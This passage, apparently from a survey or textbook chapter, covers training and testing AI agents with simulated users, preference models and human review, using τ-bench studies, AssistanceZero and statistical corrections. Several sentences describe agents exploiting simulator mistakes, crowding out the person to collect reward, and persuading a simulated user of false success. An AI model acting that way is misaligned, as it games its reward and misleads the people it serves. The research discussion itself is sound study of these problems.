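When the participants and τ-bench disagreed, either could be wrong. τ-bench compares the final database with a single correct version, so it can reject another valid solution, and later audits found faults in some of its tasks and rewards. Participants who wrongly believed the agent's confirmation never received a parcel or a bill that would have shown the mistake. Some disagreements may also involve correct refusals, where the agent did its job but the customer didn't get what they wanted. When participants said that a company rule had prevented the task and the agent had explained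 it, the agent earned the full reward 81% of the time.

Ratings by simulated customers have a different bias. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the same questions as the participants. Its ratings were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale for the agent's resemblance to a human representative and by 18% for overall performance. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. A developer who replaced the automatic reward with these ratings would mostly reward the agent for qualities that people did not notice.

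### Different groups of customers

An average over all customers can also hide large differences between them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent succeeded on 45.2% of tasks with American participants, compared with 50.0% when GPT-4o played the customer.

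Among the Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, so they cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from those among young Americans.

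The simulated customers also predicted the agent's success less accurately for some groups of speakers than for others. At a given level of difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points from its rate with Standard American English speakers, and by 20.3 points from its rate with African American Vernacular English speakers.

Part of these differences arises because Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty by the agent's success in five runs with a simulated customer. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, so the hardest level probably includes tasks that the agent failed five times by chance. People succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks at that level. This problem affects every group of people equally, so it does not explain why the simulator matched some groups better than others.

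Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the difference for some groups and increased it for others. Limiting the simulator's politeness reduced the average difference by 4.9 points for African American Vernacular English speakers and by 6.2 for Indians, but increased it by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the difference for Indians by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and city increased it for Kenyans by 8.6.

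An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

Simulated conversations can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In the human failures, the customer was usually responsible, having misunderstood the instructions or carried out only part of them. An agent for real customers has to recover from such mistakes, and simulated tests contain fewer of them.

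### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

In both studies, the researchers told participants what to want, so nobody could lose interest in the purchase. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. Chen distinguishes communicative fidelity (writing like a customer) from decision fidelity (deciding like one).

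For 374 of the conversations, Chen gave a language model the customer's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, then asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model classified both this message and the real one by how close the customer seemed to buying.

| Customer's next message | Later did not pay: real | Simulated | Later paid: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
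| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator mostly made reluctant people seem undecided. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?" Among people who never paid, the simulator did not increase the share of messages that suggested an imminent purchase, which was 4.3% for both real and simulated messages.

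The error was largest after the agent had promoted the service. Simulated customers then seemed to consider the purchase 75.2% of the time, compared with 45.3% for real customers. After a neutral question, the two groups differed by only about one percentage point. Chen did not train an agent on these responses, but a travel-booking agent trained on similar ones could easily learn to push seat upgrades on people who only want to change a flight.

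Chen then added an instruction that the simulated customer could be uninterested, curt or impatient. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), the simulator's average error went from 0.24 too high to 0.04 too low. But it was now 0.10 too high for customers who never paid and 0.19 too low for those who did. Chen concludes that the instruction only shifted the error, because the simulator cannot identify which customers should lose interest.

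The problem with this conclusion is that any simulator that isn't given the outcome of the conversation would show some of the difference that Chen found. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One then writes "busy" and never pays, while the other asks about the price and pays. Given only the conversation so far, the best possible simulator would give each reply half the time. Its replies would still seem too interested compared with the first customer's and too reluctant compared with the second's. The result about promotion is more secure, because that comparison doesn't divide customers by what they did later.

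A developer can put the simulated customer's level of interest on its goal card, since a real customer knows how interested they are. For example, a card might describe a traveller who will abandon the booking if the agent asks for the same detail twice. The developer still needs real records to know how many travellers would do this. Chen's figures come from a single service in one language and cover only the next message, so they may not apply to travel.

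### Practising with the wrong partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found an early form of the training problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, and earn 20 points for serving the soup. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with other agents, and others trained with a model fitted to recordings of people playing together.

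Training against other agents works well in competitive games because an opponent's mistake helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of the paper's examples, an agent expects 8 points because it assumes its partner will choose the best move. The partner chooses a different move, and the agent gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

The agents that had practised only with other agents scored very well with their usual partners but much worse with a second model of human play, which the researchers had fitted to separate recordings. Agents that had practised with the first human model did much better with the second. The pattern was weaker with real people. Practice with the first human model helped in most of the five kitchens, and significantly in some.

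The human model helped even though it wasn't very good. The researchers recorded only about 16 games per kitchen and fitted the model to some of them. It sometimes got stuck repeating the same move until a simple rule freed it. But a poor model can also do harm, because a planning program that relied on such a model could get stuck with its partner and score badly.

Variety among training partners matters too. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents. In one kitchen, only the agent trained on a wide range of ways to share the work scored significantly higher with them than an expert human partner did. But variety only helps if it covers what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with a varied pool of partners and then met a player who wanted to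 cook tomato soup. The agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Similarly, if a thousand simulated travellers have different moods but all want the lowest fare, practising with them would not prepare an agent for somebody who cares about the connection.

### People judge the trained assistants

Suh and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea with language models. The assistants they trained differed only in the simulated user they trained with. They asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. For at least five turns, participants read both replies side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

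| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on a fitted user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on a fitted user, against trained on a role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

After the assistant was trained on the role-played user, the judges' average score for its conversations with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. Participants often described the assistant trained on the fitted user as more natural and attentive to context, though some found its writing too long when they wanted a short text.

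The study with these participants covered only the simplest kind of role-played user. The evidence about personas, simulator size and task type comes from judge models on WildBench, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In those tests, varied personas narrowed but did not close the gap between the role-played user and the fitted user, so they might have improved the result with people too.

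Increasing the size of the fitted user's model from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of WildBench's requirements that the trained assistant met from 60.7% to 64.8%. Giving the role-played user a newer model, of the same size or larger, made no significant difference.

The benefit of training on the fitted user also depended on the task. In creative writing, the assistant trained on the fitted user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained on the simplest role-played user, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Since the human study covered only writing, it probably measured the benefit where it is largest. An agent that changes flights also has to issue correct commands, so it may gain less.

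A role-played user can evidently be good enough for some kinds of training. Suh and colleagues took the prompt for their simplest role-played user from CollabLLM, whose trained writing assistant satisfied people more than the original did. The two projects differ in the size of the assistant, the scoring of replies and much else, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

### Realism and usefulness

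A simulator whose messages are more like people's isn't always better at predicting an agent's success or training a better agent. In the τ-bench comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the least realistic simulated customers, with a realism index of 60.3. But the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8.1 percentage points across difficulty levels, the same as the average difference between groups of people. GPT-5.1 was more realistic, with an index of 73.5, but the difference in success rates was 17.2 points.

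One reason is that an index of realism counts many habits that hardly affect the task. GPT-5-mini used long dashes in 59% of its messages, while people used them in 1.7% of theirs. This difference lowers the model's style score but has no obvious effect on a booking. But a single detail, such as whether a traveller mentions Saturday's wedding unprompted, can determine whether the agent has to learn to ask. A simulator could match people's average message length and politeness and still reveal the wedding in its first message every time.

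Training also changes the agent, so a simulator has to remain realistic in situations that its data never covered. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant may steer conversations towards such situations and exploit the simulator's mistakes there. Checking the simulator's realism on recorded conversations cannot rule this out, because the assistant's replies in them are fixed.

Still, the two qualities are related. Among the simulators that Suh and colleagues fitted, the larger ones predicted real users' messages better and also trained better assistants. But this depends on data from the right setting. UserLM-8B learned from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and its index on τ-bench was only 62.0. People chatting with ChatGPT seldom follow a detailed brief about returning a water bottle, so their messages contain little about how such customers behave.

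### Why a better model can be a worse customer

Companies train general models to be helpful, clear and good at following instructions, while customers are often vague, impatient or distracted. A more capable model may be better at stating everything on its goal card, which would make the agent's work easier than it would be with a real customer. Suh and colleagues similarly suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person.

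Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7. Claude 3 Haiku, a small early model, scored 61.8, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. OpenAI's models were an exception, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Newer models have not solved the problem, though. In tests of MIMESIS, the agent's τ-bench success rate was about 20 points higher when leading commercial models simulated the users than when it worked with people.

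The evidence contradicts the assumption that replacing the simulator with the latest model makes a test more realistic. Better general models may still help in other ways, such as by keeping track of a long goal card. A company could also train such a model to imitate customers, as Suh and colleagues did with smaller models.

### Testing with several simulated users

Testing an agent with other simulated users can reveal whether it does well only with the one it trained on. Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with several simulated users and had judge models score it out of 100. The scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because some simulated users are easier to please.

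| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained on the role-played user | Trained on the fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-played with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

With the first simulated user, the two trained assistants look equally good. With the others, the assistant trained on the fitted user does better, and people preferred it too. The last row is the most informative, because neither assistant had trained on that simulator and its data came from a later period, when ChatGPT ran on different models. Yet in all four rows, the assistant trained on the role-played user scores at least 11 points higher than the untrained one, an improvement that did not show up in the human study.

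Agreement between simulators is weak evidence that their results are accurate if they make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds with 64% of real travellers, but with 74%, 76% and 78% of the travellers simulated by three commercial models. The three results are close together, so their average of 76% looks precise, but it is 12 points too high. Adding more models with similar training would make the average more stable without bringing it closer to 64%.

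A simulator that inflates success rates may still be good enough for choosing between two agents if it inflates both rates equally. In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam suggests testing several pairs of agent versions to see whether simulated and real conversations rank them the same way. A simulator that passes this test could help a company decide which version to release, even if it cannot predict how often that version will succeed. Neither of the τ-bench studies can show whether simulated and real users rank agents the same way, because people talked to only one agent in each study.

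## How can the three sources be combined and checked against one another?

Preference models, people in the training loop and simulated users go wrong in different ways, so a developer can use each to catch some of the others' mistakes. The table compares them for the flight agent.

| | Preference model | People in the loop | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer observes | Which of two recorded attempts a rater picked | What people say, correct, cancel or keep | A whole conversation and booking, with the traveller's goal known |
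| When | Usually before the trip | During the task, just after it or after the trip | Before any customer uses the agent |
| Whose judgement | Mostly paid raters | Travellers, or staff who supervise the agent | Whoever wrote the goal cards, or the users whose messages trained the simulator |
| Cost | Moderate for the comparisons, then almost nothing per score | High, in people's time and in real mistakes | Low per conversation |
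| Rare cases | Only those that somebody put in front of raters | Turn up by themselves, but slowly | Any that the developer thinks to write |
| Typical error | High scores for unfamiliar behaviour or for faults that raters couldn't see | Approval of whatever sounds good; silence that could mean anything | Customers who cooperate too readily |

If one language model plays the traveller and also judges the attempts, a booking that passes both has really had only one check.

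### An order of work for the flight agent

A developer could build the agent in seven steps. At each step, certain results should stop the process until someone finds the cause. The thresholds here are examples.

1. Agree on outcomes and limits with travellers, the staff who deal with missed connections, and somebody who knows the airlines' rules. They decide what the agent may book without asking, what it must never do (such as claim a false discount), and which outcomes to record. Small multiple-choice decisions make this easier. In the website experiments of Zhou and colleagues, sites built after such questions met 66% of the requirements according to a judge model, compared with 34% for sites built without them. If the people affected can't agree on what the agent may decide alone, it should only propose bookings.

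2. Gather comparisons of whole attempts, and give raters the tool results and the facts about the traveller's situation. Set some pairs aside before fitting the preference model. Training should wait if the model predicts those pairs no better than a simple rule such as "the cheaper fare wins", or if it gives higher scores to attempts that break the agreed limits.

3. Fit a simulator on one set of users. Divide the data by person, because a traveller whose conversations appear in both the training and test data makes the simulator look better than it is. Reject the simulator if its checks miss faults that the developer has planted in it on purpose.

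4. Train the agent with programs checking the date, name and fare cap, and the preference model scoring the rest. Track things the reward leaves out, such as the number of questions and changes to other bookings. Stop if the reward keeps rising while scores from a second simulator, or from a preference model fitted to different raters, start to fall.

5. Test the agent on people whose data went into neither model. A high simulated score can't make up for a low human one. The agent goes back to training if it falls short of the agreed success rate, overall or for any group of travellers, or if it breaks a limit in a way that nobody can undo.

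6. Release it to a few travellers and record arrivals, costs and cancellations, which supply the hindsight that a rating on the day of booking lacks. Suppose the company accepts missed connections on 5% of tight bookings, and halts the release if there are ten among the first 100. If the true rate is 5%, bad luck triggers this rule about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 15%, the rule halts the release about 94% of the time.

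7. Feed surprises back, meaning cases that turned out differently from what the preference model or the simulator predicted. Some become new comparisons or goal cards, and others stay out of training so that they can serve as tests. If the same surprise returns after retraining, more data of the same kind probably won't help, and the agreed outcomes may have left something out.

The last two steps take much longer for a flight agent than for Cursor's coding agent, because a trip may be weeks away.

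### Planting faults in the simulator

A simulator that passes every check may be good, or the checks may be missing its faults. To distinguish these cases, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as web apps and games, using both an ordinary simulated user and a damaged one for each session. The ten kinds of damage included giving the simulated user the wrong goal, removing its requirements, and making it stop too early, approve broken work or favour one agent over the others.

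Sets of checks from three earlier studies caught six, five and six of the ten faults. None of the sets caught the favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked. Their combined scores rated simulated users that approved broken work above undamaged ones. In one of the three sets, the best individual score also did so in about 99% of comparisons between groups of replays.

A check can fail like this even when it is calculated correctly. The undamaged simulator sent more messages per session than real users did, so cutting its conversations short brought their length closer to that of real ones. Some measures of realism therefore improved, even though the simulated users were leaving before they had inspected the work.

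The team's own checks caught all ten faults. They test whether simulated users rank agents in the right order, behave like real users as a group, and individually keep the goal, requirements and manner of the people they represent. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same team designed the faults and the checks, and counted a fault as caught if any one of several scores fell reliably. Picking out individual bad conversations was much harder. Given one damaged and one undamaged replay, the best score identified the undamaged one 62% of the time in a test that pooled five kinds of damage, where guessing would give 50%. The team's scores for group behaviour did no better than chance when only half of a group approved broken work.

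So this kind of test can reject a simulator that is bad throughout, but it can't be relied on to filter the bad conversations out of a mixed set. For the flight agent, the developer might instruct a copy of the simulated traveller to accept any day the agent offers. If the realism score doesn't fall, a good score for the original simulator is only weak evidence that it is realistic.

### Correcting 5,000 simulated results with 200 human ones

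*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that a perfect user simulator would probably be as hard to build as human-level AI. But a developer can measure an imperfect simulator's error and correct for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to do this when predictions are plentiful and trustworthy measurements are scarce. For an average, this method is the same as what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

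Suppose the flight agent succeeds in 78% of 5,000 simulated runs. The developer also takes 200 tasks, drawn at random from the same kinds of request, and runs each one with both a person and the simulator. The agent succeeds with people in 64% of them and with the simulator in 77%. The correction is:

corrected rate = simulated rate on the large set − (simulated rate − human rate on the paired tasks)

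This gives 78 − (77 − 64), or 65%, which is the same as 64 + (78 − 77). The 64 comes from people, and the simulator only adds one point to adjust for the 200 paired tasks being slightly harder than the rest.

The uncorrected 78% has a standard error of only about 0.6 points, which leaves out the simulator's bias. For the corrected rate, the formula is:

standard error = √(variance of the paired differences / n + variance of the simulated results / N)

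Here n is 200 and N is 5,000. A paired difference is 1 if the agent succeeded only with the simulator, −1 if it succeeded only with the person, and 0 if the two results match. The table shows this calculation for two simulators that have the same average error but disagree with people on different numbers of tasks.

| | Results differ on 15% of tasks | Results differ on 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
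| Success only with the simulator | 28 tasks | 43 tasks |
| Success only with the person | 2 tasks | 17 tasks |
| Variance of the differences | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Standard error, corrected rate | 2.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Standard error, human runs alone | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |

With the second simulator, the developer would have done better to ignore the 5,000 simulated runs. In this example, simulated runs help only if there is disagreement on fewer than about 24% of tasks.

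A simulator's average error therefore matters much less than whether it gets individual tasks right. If it is always too generous by the same amount, the correction removes the error. A simulator with the correct average of 64%, but whose successes were unrelated to people's, would give a standard error of 4.8 points, the worst in this example. Increasing the simulated runs from 5,000 to 50,000 leaves the first simulator's standard error at about 2.6 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 paired tasks.

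Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the bad case by giving the simulator a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate on the large set − simulated rate on the paired tasks)

The weight λ is estimated from the data. At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human runs. In the example, the best λ is about 0.75 for the first simulator and 0.34 for the second, and the standard errors fall to 2.5 and 3.2. The result is essentially never worse than using the human runs alone, though the second simulator now improves on them only slightly.

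A developer often wants to know which of two agents is better, and by how much. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) adapted the method to this question, tested it on machine translation, and showed that the share of human judgements saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. Applied to a single success rate, the same rule gives savings of about 46% for the first flight simulator, whose correlation with people is 0.68, but only 9% for the second, whose correlation is 0.31.

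In their experiments, when a language model's scores replaced people's without the correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, compared with close to 95% with the correction. Giving the two systems different inputs instead of the same ones raised the variance by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset, so the old and new versions of the flight agent should be tested on the same requests. The savings may not carry over to the flight agent, though, because scores for translated sentences are simpler than results from long conversations. With few human scores, the usual normal approximation can also too often find a difference where none exists, and Gao and colleagues found a permutation test more reliable.

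If the developer calculates the correction from the same 200 people whose data were used to fit the simulator, the simulator will match them unusually well. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, found that reusing data in this way makes the intervals too narrow. When there are too few people for two separate groups, the developer can use the same records for fitting and correction with the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). The developer fits the simulator repeatedly, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and measures its error on the part left out.

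Missing results are a worse problem. If annoyed travellers leave before anyone can record what happened, the human success rate is too high even before the correction is applied. Song and colleagues found that every method, including using human data alone, gave biased estimates when the missing results differed systematically from the recorded ones. The correction also estimates only what people were asked to judge. If they rate the agent on the day of booking, the corrected figure estimates approval on that day and doesn't account for connections missed on Friday.

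In a related approach, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human-labelled cases to estimate how often a judge model accepts good and bad work, then accounts for those rates when testing the agent on a large set. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful bookings and 30% of failed ones, and accepts 69% of all bookings. The true success rate is then (69 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 65%. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new cases, which is doubtful once an agent has trained against that judge.

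### Which cases should go to people?

People can review only a small part of what an agent does, so it makes sense for them to review cases where the preference model and the simulator disagree. If the preference model gives a booking a high score but the simulated traveller complains, one of them is wrong, and a person can find out which.

Suppose the two disagree on 1,000 of the 5,000 simulated runs, and that on those runs the simulator overstates success by 40 points and differs from people on 42% of tasks. On the other 4,000, it overstates success by about 6 points and differs from people on 8% of tasks. Overall, this matches the simulator in the first column of the table, which overstates success by 13 points and differs from people on 15% of tasks. A random sample of 200 tasks would include about 30 of its mistakes, while a sample of 100 tasks from each group would include about 50.

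But the developer has to weight each group's results by its share of all runs, 20% and 80%. This gives a correction of 13 points and a corrected success rate of 65%. A plain average of those 200 results would give a correction of 23 points and a success rate of 55%, which is too low. With the weighting, the standard error is about 2.5 points, hardly better than the 2.6 from a random sample, so in this example choosing cases by disagreement is mainly useful for finding faults to fix.

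In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, selecting cases on which models disagree sometimes did worse than selecting at random. Models may disagree about a case because it is confusing, and then a person's answer may not be much use. *Metric Match* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing a small subset of items for people to label when a developer wants to know how reliable a judge model is.

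High stakes are a separate reason to involve people. If one booking in 500 involves a traveller who would lose a visa appointment, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. The developer should write such cases deliberately and have people review all of them, even when every model is confident. Unfamiliar situations also need human review. A preference model and a simulator that have both seen only single-ticket bookings may both approve a risky combination of two tickets, so comparing them won't reveal the error. A program can flag bookings with features that were rare or absent in the training data. Some review slots should still go to randomly chosen cases, because only those can reveal a type of mistake nobody thought to look for.

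### Leaving the goal uncertain

All of this tries to get the reward right before the agent acts on it. An assistance game instead treats the agent's ignorance of the goal as part of the problem. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to work by Fern and others in 2014 and by Hadfield-Menell and others in 2016. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

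R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action, and θ describes the goal. Only the person knows θ. The assistant tries to maximise the total shared reward, so it benefits from learning θ. For the flight agent, θ is roughly what a simulated traveller's goal card contains.

In this setting, the value of a question depends on how unsure the agent is. In the earlier figures, a tight connection is worth 1 to a flexible traveller and -10 to one with an important event, while the safer flight is worth 0 to both. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance of an important event, booking the tight connection immediately is worth 0.45 on average. Finding out first raises this to 0.95, so asking is worthwhile if the trouble it causes is less than 0.5. At a 1% chance, the question is worth only 0.1. This removes the need to set a separate penalty or bonus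 for questions, but someone still has to estimate how much they bother the traveller.

The reward depends on the true goal, so persuading the traveller that a bad flight is good earns the assistant no reward. But during training, the developer must supply both the possible goals and a model of how people with those goals behave. Shah and others showed in 2020 that once the model of the person is fixed, finding the best assistant is an ordinary problem of acting with incomplete information, though such problems can be extremely hard to solve.

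### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach on house-building in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it has to infer the goal from what the person builds and corrects.

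With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early blocks were wrong. After several adjustments, it contributed about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and the researchers warn that this could encourage it to keep the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by planning ahead. A single neural network suggests actions, estimates how well things will go, and predicts both which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. AssistanceZero uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action. PPO had failed with the same simulated person, but AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and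 cut the person's block actions from 200 to 158.

To build the simulated person, the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. The researchers compared eight models of human behaviour. The table shows the average share of the house that three of these models completed alone, next to the figures for real people.

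| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that plans for the highest reward | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Model that imitates people | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The first model is far too efficient, and the second falls behind because its small errors accumulate. The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight models, then tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with models that mix imitation and planning did best.

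Sixteen new people then tested AssistanceZero, the assistant trained with the mixed model. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They were not told which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones.

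This is good evidence that a rough model of people, built from very little data, can be used to train an assistant that helps real people. But the study had no comparison with full RLHF. A blueprint also makes the goal unusually clear, whereas travellers may not know what they want until the agent offers them a choice.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to assistance games is that the agent interprets everything a person does through its model of that person. Suppose 40% of travellers have an important event. The agent asks whether a tight connection is all right, and the traveller replies "fine". According to the agent's model, 90% of flexible travellers would say this, but 5% of those with an event would. The agent therefore puts the chance of an event at about 4% and values the tight connection at +0.6.

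In reality, 40% of the travellers with an event also type "fine", because they are busy and haven't thought about the delay. The true chance that a traveller who types "fine" has an event is therefore 23%, and the booking is worth −1.5 on average. The agent asked, but it treated the answer as stronger evidence than it was. It would have done better to book the safer flight without asking.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending assistance games to language models by having one model play a person with a described task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. The judge would know the task, so an assistant that only convinced the simulated person it had succeeded would still get a low reward. This would remove one incentive to deceive, but the agent would depend on how realistically the simulated person reveals the goal. A developer can check that realism by asking real travellers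 about their plans after they have answered the agent and counting how many of those with an important event had said "fine".
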